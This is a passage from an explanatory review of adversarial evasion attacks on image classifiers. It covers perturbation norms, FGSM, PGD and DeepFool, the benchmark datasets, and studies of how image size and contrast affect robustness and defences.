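# How Image Size and Contrast Affect Adversarial Attacks and Defences on Image Classifiers

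## Image classifiers, evasion attacks and the benchmark datasets

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters using labelled examples. An evasion attack changes a picture so that an already trained classifier returns a wrong label. The change can be too small for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported this effect in deep networks and called the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

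Researchers have since studied the effect mostly on a few public image datasets. Classifiers for some of these datasets resist attack much better than classifiers for others. The datasets also differ in image size and contrast (roughly, the gap between light and dark values), so both are plausible explanations for the difference in resistance.

### Images, classifiers and losses

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A grey pixel holds one number, its brightness, and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. The input dimension d is the total number of these values, which is height times width times the number of colour channels. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). One step of the original encoding is then 1/255, or about 0.004. On this scale an image is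 a vector x of d numbers, a point in the d-dimensional cube [0,1]^d. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) uses this setup.

A classifier f with parameters θ assigns one of k labels to each image x. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training changes θ to lower the average loss over the training images.

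The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. (Tampering with the training data is called a poisoning attack and is a separate subject.) The attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large, while keeping the size of δ within a perturbation budget ε and all values of x + δ between 0 and 1, so that it is still a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest δ that produces it. Both versions are still in use, so some papers report accuracy at a given budget and others report the average size of δ.

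### Three ways to measure a change

"Size of δ" can mean several things. For example, an image of four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), could be changed in two ways. Change A moves every pixel by 0.1, some up and some down. Change B moves only the first pixel, by 0.2.

| | Change A: (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | Change B: (+0.2, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm: largest single change | 0.1 | 0.2 |
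| L2 norm: square root of the sum of squares | √0.04 = 0.2 | √0.04 = 0.2 |
| Mean squared error (MSE): sum of squares divided by d | 0.04 / 4 = 0.01 | 0.04 / 4 = 0.01 |

Changes A and B have the same L2 norm and the same MSE, but the L∞ norm of B is twice that of A. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 may therefore use A but not B, and the budget doesn't limit how many pixels change. The L2 norm adds up over pixels while the MSE averages over them, so converting a budget between the two requires d. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion by the square root of the MSE, which is 0.1 for both changes.

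A budget is also meaningful only relative to the pixel scale, which needs checking in early papers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled the GoogLeNet network on a photograph with ε = 0.007. That figure corresponded to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converted the pixel values. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same step is about 0.004. They also used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Values between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation that high only if half of them are 0 and half are 1, so this ε is not a tenth of the ordinary pixel range.

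### How the standard attacks work

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of d numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM uses only the signs of these numbers, moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose the gradient at the four-pixel image is (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and ε is 0.1. FGSM then produces change A. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, it would rise by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4, and no other change within the same L∞ budget could raise it more, because each pixel already contributes as much as it can.

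Real networks are not linear, so FGSM only approximates the best attack. It can also push pixel values below 0 or above 1, and attackers then clip them back into the valid range, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed, not for the smallest possible change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a paper on attacking and safeguarding image datasets, still uses the same formula.

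Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the attack recomputes the gradient at each new point xₜ. The projection Π brings the result back within the budget. For an L∞ budget, it moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the nearest limit and keeps all values between 0 and 1. The attack often starts at a random point within the budget, and an attacker can run it several times from different starting points. The basic iterative method (BIM) is similar but starts at the original image.

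Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final loss values lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their evidence is experimental, and they allowed that gradient methods might miss isolated, more damaging points. For the CIFAR-10 dataset, Ding and colleagues adopted their settings, with an ε of 8/255 and 10 steps of 2/255 each. The steps add up to 20/255, so the attack can reach the edge of its budget and then move along it.

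*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change to an image, usually measured in the L2 norm, that crosses the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's label switches). It repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and moves the image to that approximation's boundary. The search is greedy and may miss the smallest change, so the distance it finds is an upper estimate of the true distance to the boundary.

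### Accuracy, attackers and defences

Nearly every experiment measures clean accuracy, the percentage of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the percentage that it still labels correctly under attack within a stated budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attacker may leave images unchanged. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value because a better attack might succeed where the one tested failed, so a low figure is more trustworthy than a high one.

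Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters θ and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, or has to build the attack on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, including some trained on different images. Black-box attacks are still weaker. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box ones. Most of the experiments on image size and contrast use white-box attacks, which come closer to measuring the classifier's own robustness.

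Defences come in several kinds. Adversarial training, in the version of Mądry and colleagues, attacks the training images with PGD as training goes on and adjusts the parameters to do well on the attacked copies, which amounts to solving

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Other defences alter the input before classification, for instance by JPEG compression or smoothing, to try to remove the attacker's change. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change to a given image within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction. Without such a proof, the evidence for a defence comes from testing it against attacks, and is only as good as those attacks. A fair test requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind.

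### The benchmark datasets

Five datasets supply most of the evidence on size and contrast.

| Dataset | Images | d | Classes | Training images | Typical pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | Nearly all close to 0 or 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28 grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | Plain background, many mid-greys |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | Spread across the range |
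| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | Spread across the range |
| ImageNet | usually 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | about 1.2 million | Spread across the range |

MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images according to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*. The original images were pure black and white. According to *The MNIST Database*, the makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels, which introduced grey values through smoothing, and centred it in a 28×28 frame. At least 384 of the 784 pixels in every image are therefore blank. A histogram of the pixel values has a tall peak at 0, a smaller one near 1, and little in between. Goodfellow and colleagues called the images "essentially binary", since each pixel encodes ink or no ink, and argued that a classifier should therefore cope with quite large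 changes to a pixel.

Fashion-MNIST keeps the format of MNIST but replaces the digits with clothes, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built it because MNIST had become too easy. A support vector classifier, an older kind of learning method, labels 97.3% of test images correctly on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. To make the images, they trimmed product photographs, shrank them until the longer side measured 28 pixels, sharpened them, inverted the brightness and converted the result to grey. They left out white products because these had too little contrast with the light background, so they had partly selected the images for contrast before any experiment began. Ding and colleagues judge the pixel values to be closer to those of natural photographs than MNIST's are. Fashion-MNIST is useful here because it differs from MNIST in pixel values and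 difficulty but has the same d, 784.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 5,000 training images per class for CIFAR-10 and only 500 for CIFAR-100, whose classes include similar animals such as beaver and otter. Each dataset has 10,000 test images. Their histograms show a continuous range of pixel values, whereas MNIST's has two peaks.

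ImageNet is a much larger collection of over 14 million photographs, but in the robustness literature the name normally means a subset with 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, and classifiers usually work on a 224×224 crop. Each crop holds 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image and 192 times as many as an MNIST digit.

Image size, subject matter and the amount of training data all change from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and again from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The use of colour, the pixel histogram and the number of classes each change at one of these steps. Differences in robustness between these datasets therefore can't by themselves show which factor is responsible.

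### Changing one property at a time

Better evidence comes from taking one dataset and altering only the size or only the contrast of its images. Researchers can change the size simply by resampling each image to a larger or smaller grid, but to change the contrast they must first define it. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that most definitions divide a difference in luminance by the average luminance, and add that high-contrast images have pixel values spread over a wider range. The spread around the average is what matters for attacks, and the standard deviation of the pixel values is a convenient measure of it.

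Ding and colleagues rescale images with the formula α(x − 0.5) + 0.5, applied to every pixel value. With α = 0.5 the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) becomes (0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.45). The average stays at 0.5, and the standard deviation falls from about 0.25 to about 0.13. With α = 2 the formula gives (−0.1, 0.5, 1.3, 0.3), which is no longer a valid image until someone clips the first value to 0 and the third to 1. Lowering contrast in this way is reversible, apart from rounding. Raising it can destroy detail. (Saturation, a different transformation, pushes values towards 0 and 1 without clipping.)

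The meaning of a result also depends on which images the researcher alters. A researcher can change the whole dataset, train a new classifier on the changed training images and attack it on the changed test images. Ding and colleagues do this, as do Pan and Zufelt, who train a separate network for each contrast setting. A researcher can also keep an existing classifier and change only the test images. Accuracy may then drop simply because the test images differ from those used in training, so the drop is weak evidence that low-contrast or large images are inherently harder to defend.

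Retraining removes that problem, but the result still depends on the network and the training method, and a different method might do better on the same images. Low robust accuracy after retraining could therefore reflect a limit set by the images or a weakness of the classifiers that people currently know how to train.

The experiments test whether changing only the size or only the contrast of a dataset's images affects how small a successful attack can be and how well defences hold.

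## Robustness results on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet compared

Interest in image size and contrast grew out of a large gap in robustness between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues quote two results for the adversarial training method that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Under the strongest PGD attack, the MNIST classifier kept 89.3% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 classifier kept only 45.8% at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), which let the attacker change each pixel value only about a tenth as much. Without an attack, the datasets were much closer in difficulty, and the best accuracies at the time differed by less than 3 percentage points.

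### The best listed results

Those figures are now out of date, at least for CIFAR-10. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD. It excludes classifiers that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which can lower a classifier's listed score.

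The table gives the top entries as of May 2026, with the 2017 results for comparison. RobustBench has no MNIST ranking. A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and width. Swin-L is a large transformer, a type of network first developed for text.

| Dataset | Budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
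| MNIST (2017) | L∞, 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues' method | – | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (2017) | L∞, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with masked images | 78.62% | 59.68% |

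The 44.04% comes from an early edition of the RobustBench ranking, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. It is slightly below the 45.8% that Ding and colleagues quote, because the ranking uses AutoAttack, a stronger test. Classifiers trained without a defence score 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these L∞ budgets, so any difference between the two datasets shows up only in defended classifiers.

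These are the best entries on one list, and better classifiers may exist outside it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest listed model dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the same leaders for the two CIFAR datasets. Bunzel reports top scores of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, all for MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering step to an already trained network. Croce and colleagues list the same three networks lower, at 73.10%, 42.25% and 58.92%, probably because Bunzel uses AutoAttack scores while the ranking also accounts for other attacks. The lower figures are safer because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

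Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points between 2017 and 2024. The images and the attack budget stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from larger networks, more training data and better training. Much of the original 43.5-point gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore reflected how well people could train classifiers in 2017, and the figures from that year are poor evidence of any fixed limit set by the images.

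### Converting a budget from one norm to another

The three usual L∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. By that measure the ImageNet attacker has the least freedom. To see what the budgets allow in another norm, suppose that an attacker may change each of the d pixel values by at most ε_∞. The Lp norm of a change δ is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

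which gives the L2 norm when p = 2 and the plain sum of the absolute changes, the L1 norm, when p = 1. Each of the d terms is at most ε_∞^p, so the sum is at most d·ε_∞^p. Taking the p-th root gives the largest possible Lp change:

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p).

An attacker reaches this limit by changing every pixel value by the full ε_∞. This is always possible if ε_∞ is 0.5 or less, because any value between 0 and 1 can move by 0.5 in at least one direction and stay within that range.

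For MNIST, d is 784 and its square root is 28, so the largest L2 change is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The other two budgets work the same way:

| | d | L∞ budget | Largest L2 change | Largest L1 change | Largest MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 | 235 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 | 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74 | 96 | 0.00098 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.0157 | 0.0157 × 388 = 6.09 | 2,361 | 0.00025 |

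The ranking of the perturbation budgets depends on the norm. In L∞ and MSE, MNIST has the largest budget, followed by CIFAR and then ImageNet. In L2, ImageNet's budget is 3.5 times CIFAR's, and in L1 it is the largest of the three, at ten times MNIST's. ImageNet classifiers therefore face a weaker attack than CIFAR classifiers when measured in L∞, but a stronger one when measured in L2.

If an image's width and height double and the attacker changes each pixel value by the same amount as before, the perturbation's L∞ norm and MSE stay the same, but its L2 norm doubles and its L1 norm quadruples. A claim that large images are easier or harder to attack must therefore be stated with the norm used.

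The conversion also works in only one direction. Every change within the CIFAR L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, but an L2 budget of 1.74 permits larger changes to individual pixel values. An attacker could turn three of them from 0 to 1, since √3 is about 1.73. A classifier that withstands L∞ changes of 8/255 may well fail against L2 changes of 1.74.

Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, the L2 budget of 0.5 in the table of results changes each value by 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255, well under the L∞ budget of 8/255. Bunzel treats the L2 budget as the weaker threat, which fits the higher robust accuracy of 84.97% in the L2 row. Still, neither budget contains the other, because an L2 attacker may put the entire 0.5 into a single pixel value.

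### Other differences between the benchmarks

Besides size, contrast and budget, the benchmarks differ in these ways:

- The number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000, and with more classes there are more wrong labels for an attack to reach.
- Training images per class range from 500 for CIFAR-100 to about 6,000 for MNIST, with about 1,200 for ImageNet.
- The objects vary by different amounts. Two handwritten sevens look much more alike than two photographs of dogs, which can differ in breed, pose, lighting and background.
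- Researchers use different networks. Ding and colleagues use LeNet5, a small convolutional network, for their MNIST experiments and wide residual networks for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet entry is a transformer.
- Some classifiers learn from extra data. Bunzel counts 26.5% of the listed CIFAR-10 models and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models in that group, but only one of the 30 ImageNet models.
- The attacks differ too. The MNIST figure of 89.3% comes from PGD and the current figures from AutoAttack.

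These differences make raw comparisons misleading. ImageNet's best result is 17 points above CIFAR-100's, although its images are far larger and it has ten times as many classes. But the ImageNet attacker has half the L∞ budget, and the classifier trains on more than twice as many images per class, so the gap does not show that larger images are easier to defend.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a better pair because they match in image size, number of training images and usual L∞ budget, and have similar pixel values. Croce and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16 for each dataset, both from the same 2023 training study, with robust accuracies of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. Lower clean accuracy explains only some of this 28-point gap, because the CIFAR-10 network keeps 76% of its clean accuracy under attack and the CIFAR-100 network keeps 57%. Neither image size nor contrast is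 a plausible cause. CIFAR-100 has more classes, which are more similar and have fewer examples each, and these differences can evidently produce a gap about two thirds as large as the original one between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The clean accuracy that classifiers lose when defended doesn't follow image size either. Bunzel compared defended classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The defended ones lost an average of 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. ImageNet has by far the largest images, but the loss on it is close to the loss on CIFAR-10.

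### MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the same size

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, removed several of these differences. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32×32 and gave them three colour channels, so both datasets had a d of 3,072. They trained the same three networks on each dataset: LeNet, the deeper convolutional network ResNet50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. They trained 20 copies of each network per dataset without adversarial training, starting from the same 20 sets of random weights. They attacked the networks with FGSM at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3.

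The classifiers still differed in clean accuracy. With ResNet50 it was about 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. To allow for this, Kunhardt and colleagues defined a robustness score

R = [1 / (f(ε₀)·(ε₁ − ε₀))] · ∫ f(ε) dε, with the integral running from ε₀ to ε₁,

where f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε. Here ε₀ is 0 and ε₁ is 0.3, so R is the average accuracy over the whole range of budgets, divided by the clean accuracy. It is 1 if the attack has no effect. If accuracy fell in a straight line to zero at the largest budget, R would be 0.5.

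| Network, fully trained | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 |

MNIST classifiers scored four to nine times as high. Differences in the number of pixel values, the architecture, the number of classes or the L∞ budget therefore can't explain the gap between these undefended networks. However, enlarging a digit adds no real detail, so the experiment equalises the number of pixel values without making the digits as intricate as photographs. In preliminary tests, classifiers for the enlarged MNIST images were slightly less robust than classifiers for the original images. The networks also differed, so Kunhardt and colleagues did not attribute this to the enlargement.

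Kunhardt and colleagues next tried to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the task. They averaged an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph pixel by pixel, and trained some networks to name the digit in the blend and others to name the object. Both groups saw images of the same size with nearly the same statistics. The fully trained ResNet50 scored 0.296 on digits and 0.084 on objects, and the fully connected network scored 0.150 and 0.023. The researchers concluded that the task affects robustness. Both ResNet50 scores were also lower than on the unblended images (0.572 and 0.139), which they took as evidence that the image distribution matters.

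Differences in contrast make both conclusions less certain. Averaging a digit with a photograph halves the difference between ink and background, from about 1 to about 0.5, while the limit on the attacker's perturbation stays the same. The fall from 0.572 to 0.296 could come from this loss of contrast, the clutter of the photograph, or both. The digit's strokes also tend to stand out more in the blend than the object does, so the networks that named digits may have had a stronger signal as well as a simpler task.

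The size of the MNIST advantage is also uncertain. FGSM is a weak attack, and Kunhardt and colleagues name PGD as a next step. The largest budget, 0.3, is almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so most of the range lies beyond the point where those networks' accuracy collapses. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy that did no better than chance at every budget above zero would still have an R of about 0.125. CIFAR-10 scores near 0.1 therefore indicate little more than an early collapse, and the ratios in the table are only a rough guide to the MNIST advantage.

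Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset and then retrained them on the other. For all three architectures, this raised or lowered the final R by less than 0.03 compared with training on the second dataset alone, so the advantage depended on which dataset was used last.

### What a budget of 8/255 does to a 32×32 image

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about 20 points below clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether larger networks and more data could close the gap. They used adversarial training on WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Most of the training images were artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted equations to the test loss, a mixture of the losses on clean and attacked images.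 For artificial images of perfect quality, one of the equations reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

The same work produced the top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier, which reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples. The fitted curve rises slowly from there and levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data and covers only one family of networks, so a better architecture or training method could change it.

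They next checked whether the attacked images themselves might cause the ceiling. AutoAttack had fooled their best classifier on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the people then labelled the originals. On average, the people were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the fitted curve flattens.

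Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the classifier and most raters chose the same wrong class, and the picture often showed that class clearly. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, robust accuracy rises to 79.49% for the classifier and an estimated 96.46% for people.

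So a change of 8/255 per pixel value can alter what people see in a 32×32 photograph, although the share of images affected is uncertain. All three people were members of the research team, and they also made mistakes on the unaltered images, so some images were already hard to recognise. The result also depends on the classifier under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Most CIFAR-10 images still look like their original class with changes of this size, but 100% is probably the wrong target for robust accuracy on this benchmark.

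The study used only one image size, so it is unclear whether small images are especially easy to alter in this way. The same earlier research found that changes with a small L2 norm could also mislead people about ImageNet photographs, so low resolution is not required.

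## Attacks on the same pictures at different resolutions

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of image size by enlarging small images or shrinking large ones and retraining networks on them. In most of these experiments, networks trained on larger images fail after a smaller change per pixel, although very small images can be fragile too. The total change needed to make them fail, measured in L2, often grows with image size.

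### Half, original and double size

Pan and Zufelt resized five datasets with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets at half, original and double size, and ImageNet at a quarter, half and all of the usual 224 pixels.

They trained a small convolutional network on the grey datasets and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on the colour ones. A pooling layer near the end reduced the output to a fixed size, so the same design worked for every image size. They attacked each network with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool at L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Without a defence, the results were:

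| Dataset | Image widths in pixels | Clean accuracy at original size | Most robust width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14, 28, 56 | 98.39% | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14, 28, 56 | 91.20% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16, 32, 64 | 94.77% | Trend similar to CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16, 32, 64 | 74.57% | 32 |
| ImageNet | 56, 112, 224 | 70.12% | No readable trend |

The 14×14 images did best on both grey datasets, with a single exception. On CIFAR-100 the original size did best against every attack at every budget. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 3.1% whatever the size, and Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion from differences that small. (Compression defences often changed the order of the sizes.)

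They offer two explanations for the MNIST result. A network may overfit the simple digits when it has many pixels, whereas a small image forces it to learn broader features. A small image also gives the attacker fewer pixels to change. For CIFAR-100, they add that halving the image size destroys detail the network needs to distinguish many similar classes when it has few examples to learn from. They call 32×32 a "sweet spot", large enough for the network to learn well without helping the attacker much.

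Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) had reported a similar pattern a year earlier in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. They resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so that differences in clean accuracy would not distort the comparison. As size increased, robustness first rose and then fell under FGSM, a randomised version of FGSM, and PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change, robustness was not lower for the smallest images.

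Pan and Zufelt blamed overfitting for the weakness of the larger MNIST images. Sun and colleagues also suspected overfitting, but in the smallest images, where clean accuracy dropped as well. Overfitting could in principle occur in both small and large images, but neither experiment separates its effect from those of the other changes that come with resizing, so this explanation remains a guess.

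### Problems with the resized networks

The CIFAR-10 part of Pan and Zufelt's experiment has a serious flaw. They could not train a network from scratch on the resized images to more than 65% accuracy, although they tried several learning rates and two optimisers. They therefore started from the weights of the 32×32 network and adjusted them for each new size. They acknowledge that the resulting networks may have underfitted the new sizes, which would make them easier to attack. This procedure favours 32×32, so the CIFAR-10 result adds little support for the sweet spot on CIFAR-100.

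The difficulty probably came from the training set-up. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that clean accuracy did not depend on image size for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256×256.

Pan and Zufelt trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images for every dataset, including MNIST, where a mirrored digit is often not a digit. That may be one reason their clean accuracy on MNIST was a little lower than is usual for that dataset. Their largest budget, 16/255, is only about a fifth of the 0.3 usually used for MNIST, so their MNIST result covers only weak attacks.

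The ImageNet networks had the opposite problem, in that even the smallest budget was too large. Measuring how large a change is needed to make the network misclassify each image avoids this problem.

### How much robustness resizing has to cost

Enlarging an image adds pixels but no information. Suppose we double an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block. A classifier could undo this by averaging each block and passing the smaller image to a network trained at the original size.

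An attacker who changes each of the four copies by at most ε changes their average by at most ε, so in L∞ the combined classifier is at least as robust on the large image as the original network is on the small one. The same is true in MSE, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. In L2, the combined classifier withstands changes at least twice as large, because the same MSE over four times as many values has twice the L2 norm.

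If an image's side length grows by a factor of k, a classifier need not lose any robustness in L∞ or MSE, and its L2 robustness can grow by a factor of k. Shrinking a detailed photograph before classifying it gives the same guarantee, though the lost detail may reduce clean accuracy. If a network does worse than this on large images, the weakness comes from its design or training, because a more robust classifier is possible for those images.

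Ordinary training does produce such networks. In the experiment that enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, undefended networks were more vulnerable at larger image sizes. Adversarial training with PGD gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, added empty pixels in another way, by putting a grey border around MNIST digits, for example to enlarge a 28×28 image to 34×34. They trained a convolutional network for each border width. The border did not change the digit or the L2 distance between any two images. A classifier could ignore the border completely, so robustness need not fall in any norm.

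As the border around the images widened, a smaller L2 change was enough to bring the networks' accuracy down, though this required change eventually levelled off. The networks also became less robust in L∞, and borders around Fashion-MNIST images had the same effect.

Haldar and colleagues explain this by the gap between d and the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images in a dataset vary. Their estimates of the intrinsic dimension for MNIST range from about 13 to 38, while d is 784. The network learns from the training images how to respond to changes along those few directions, but not along the rest. Every training image has the same grey values in the border, for example, so the weights attached to those pixels only add a constant to the network's calculation. Nothing in ordinary training pushes the network to remove these weights, and an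 attacker can use them by changing the border.

They also prove a version of this claim for two-layer networks. As d grows and the intrinsic dimension stays fixed, the L∞ change needed to fool the network shrinks towards zero, while the L2 change falls to a constant. The proof assumes that training has converged and that the data form well-separated clusters with random offsets in the otherwise unused directions. These are strong assumptions for photographs, and the border experiments are better evidence that trained networks rely on irrelevant pixels.

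### Shrinking high-resolution pictures

Enlarged images and grey borders are artificial. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, started instead from large pictures and shrank them to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The larger versions therefore contained real extra detail. They used three datasets:

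- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, originally 3,456×4,608 pixels.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food, originally 512×512.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, originally 1,024×1,024. The classifier must name the generator that made the image.

They tested three convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet) and a small classifier that used features from CLIP, a large network trained on images and text from the web. Each came in four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a neural network that removes noise from the input. With three datasets and four image sizes, this made 192 trained networks.

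Their attack was a form of PGD with, in practice, no limit on the size of the perturbation. The nominal L2 limit was 1,000, but the distance between an all-black and an all-white image of 400×400 pixels is only 693. The attack took up to 5,000 small steps and stopped when the label changed. They tuned the step size to keep the final change small.

This gave a distortion for each image, measured as MSE. For each network they then recorded MSE₉₀, the smallest MSE that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Without a fixed budget, they could compare even the undefended networks, which on Food-30 failed after typical changes of less than 1/255 per pixel value. Pan and Zufelt's smallest budget was 2/255, which probably explains why their ImageNet networks all collapsed.

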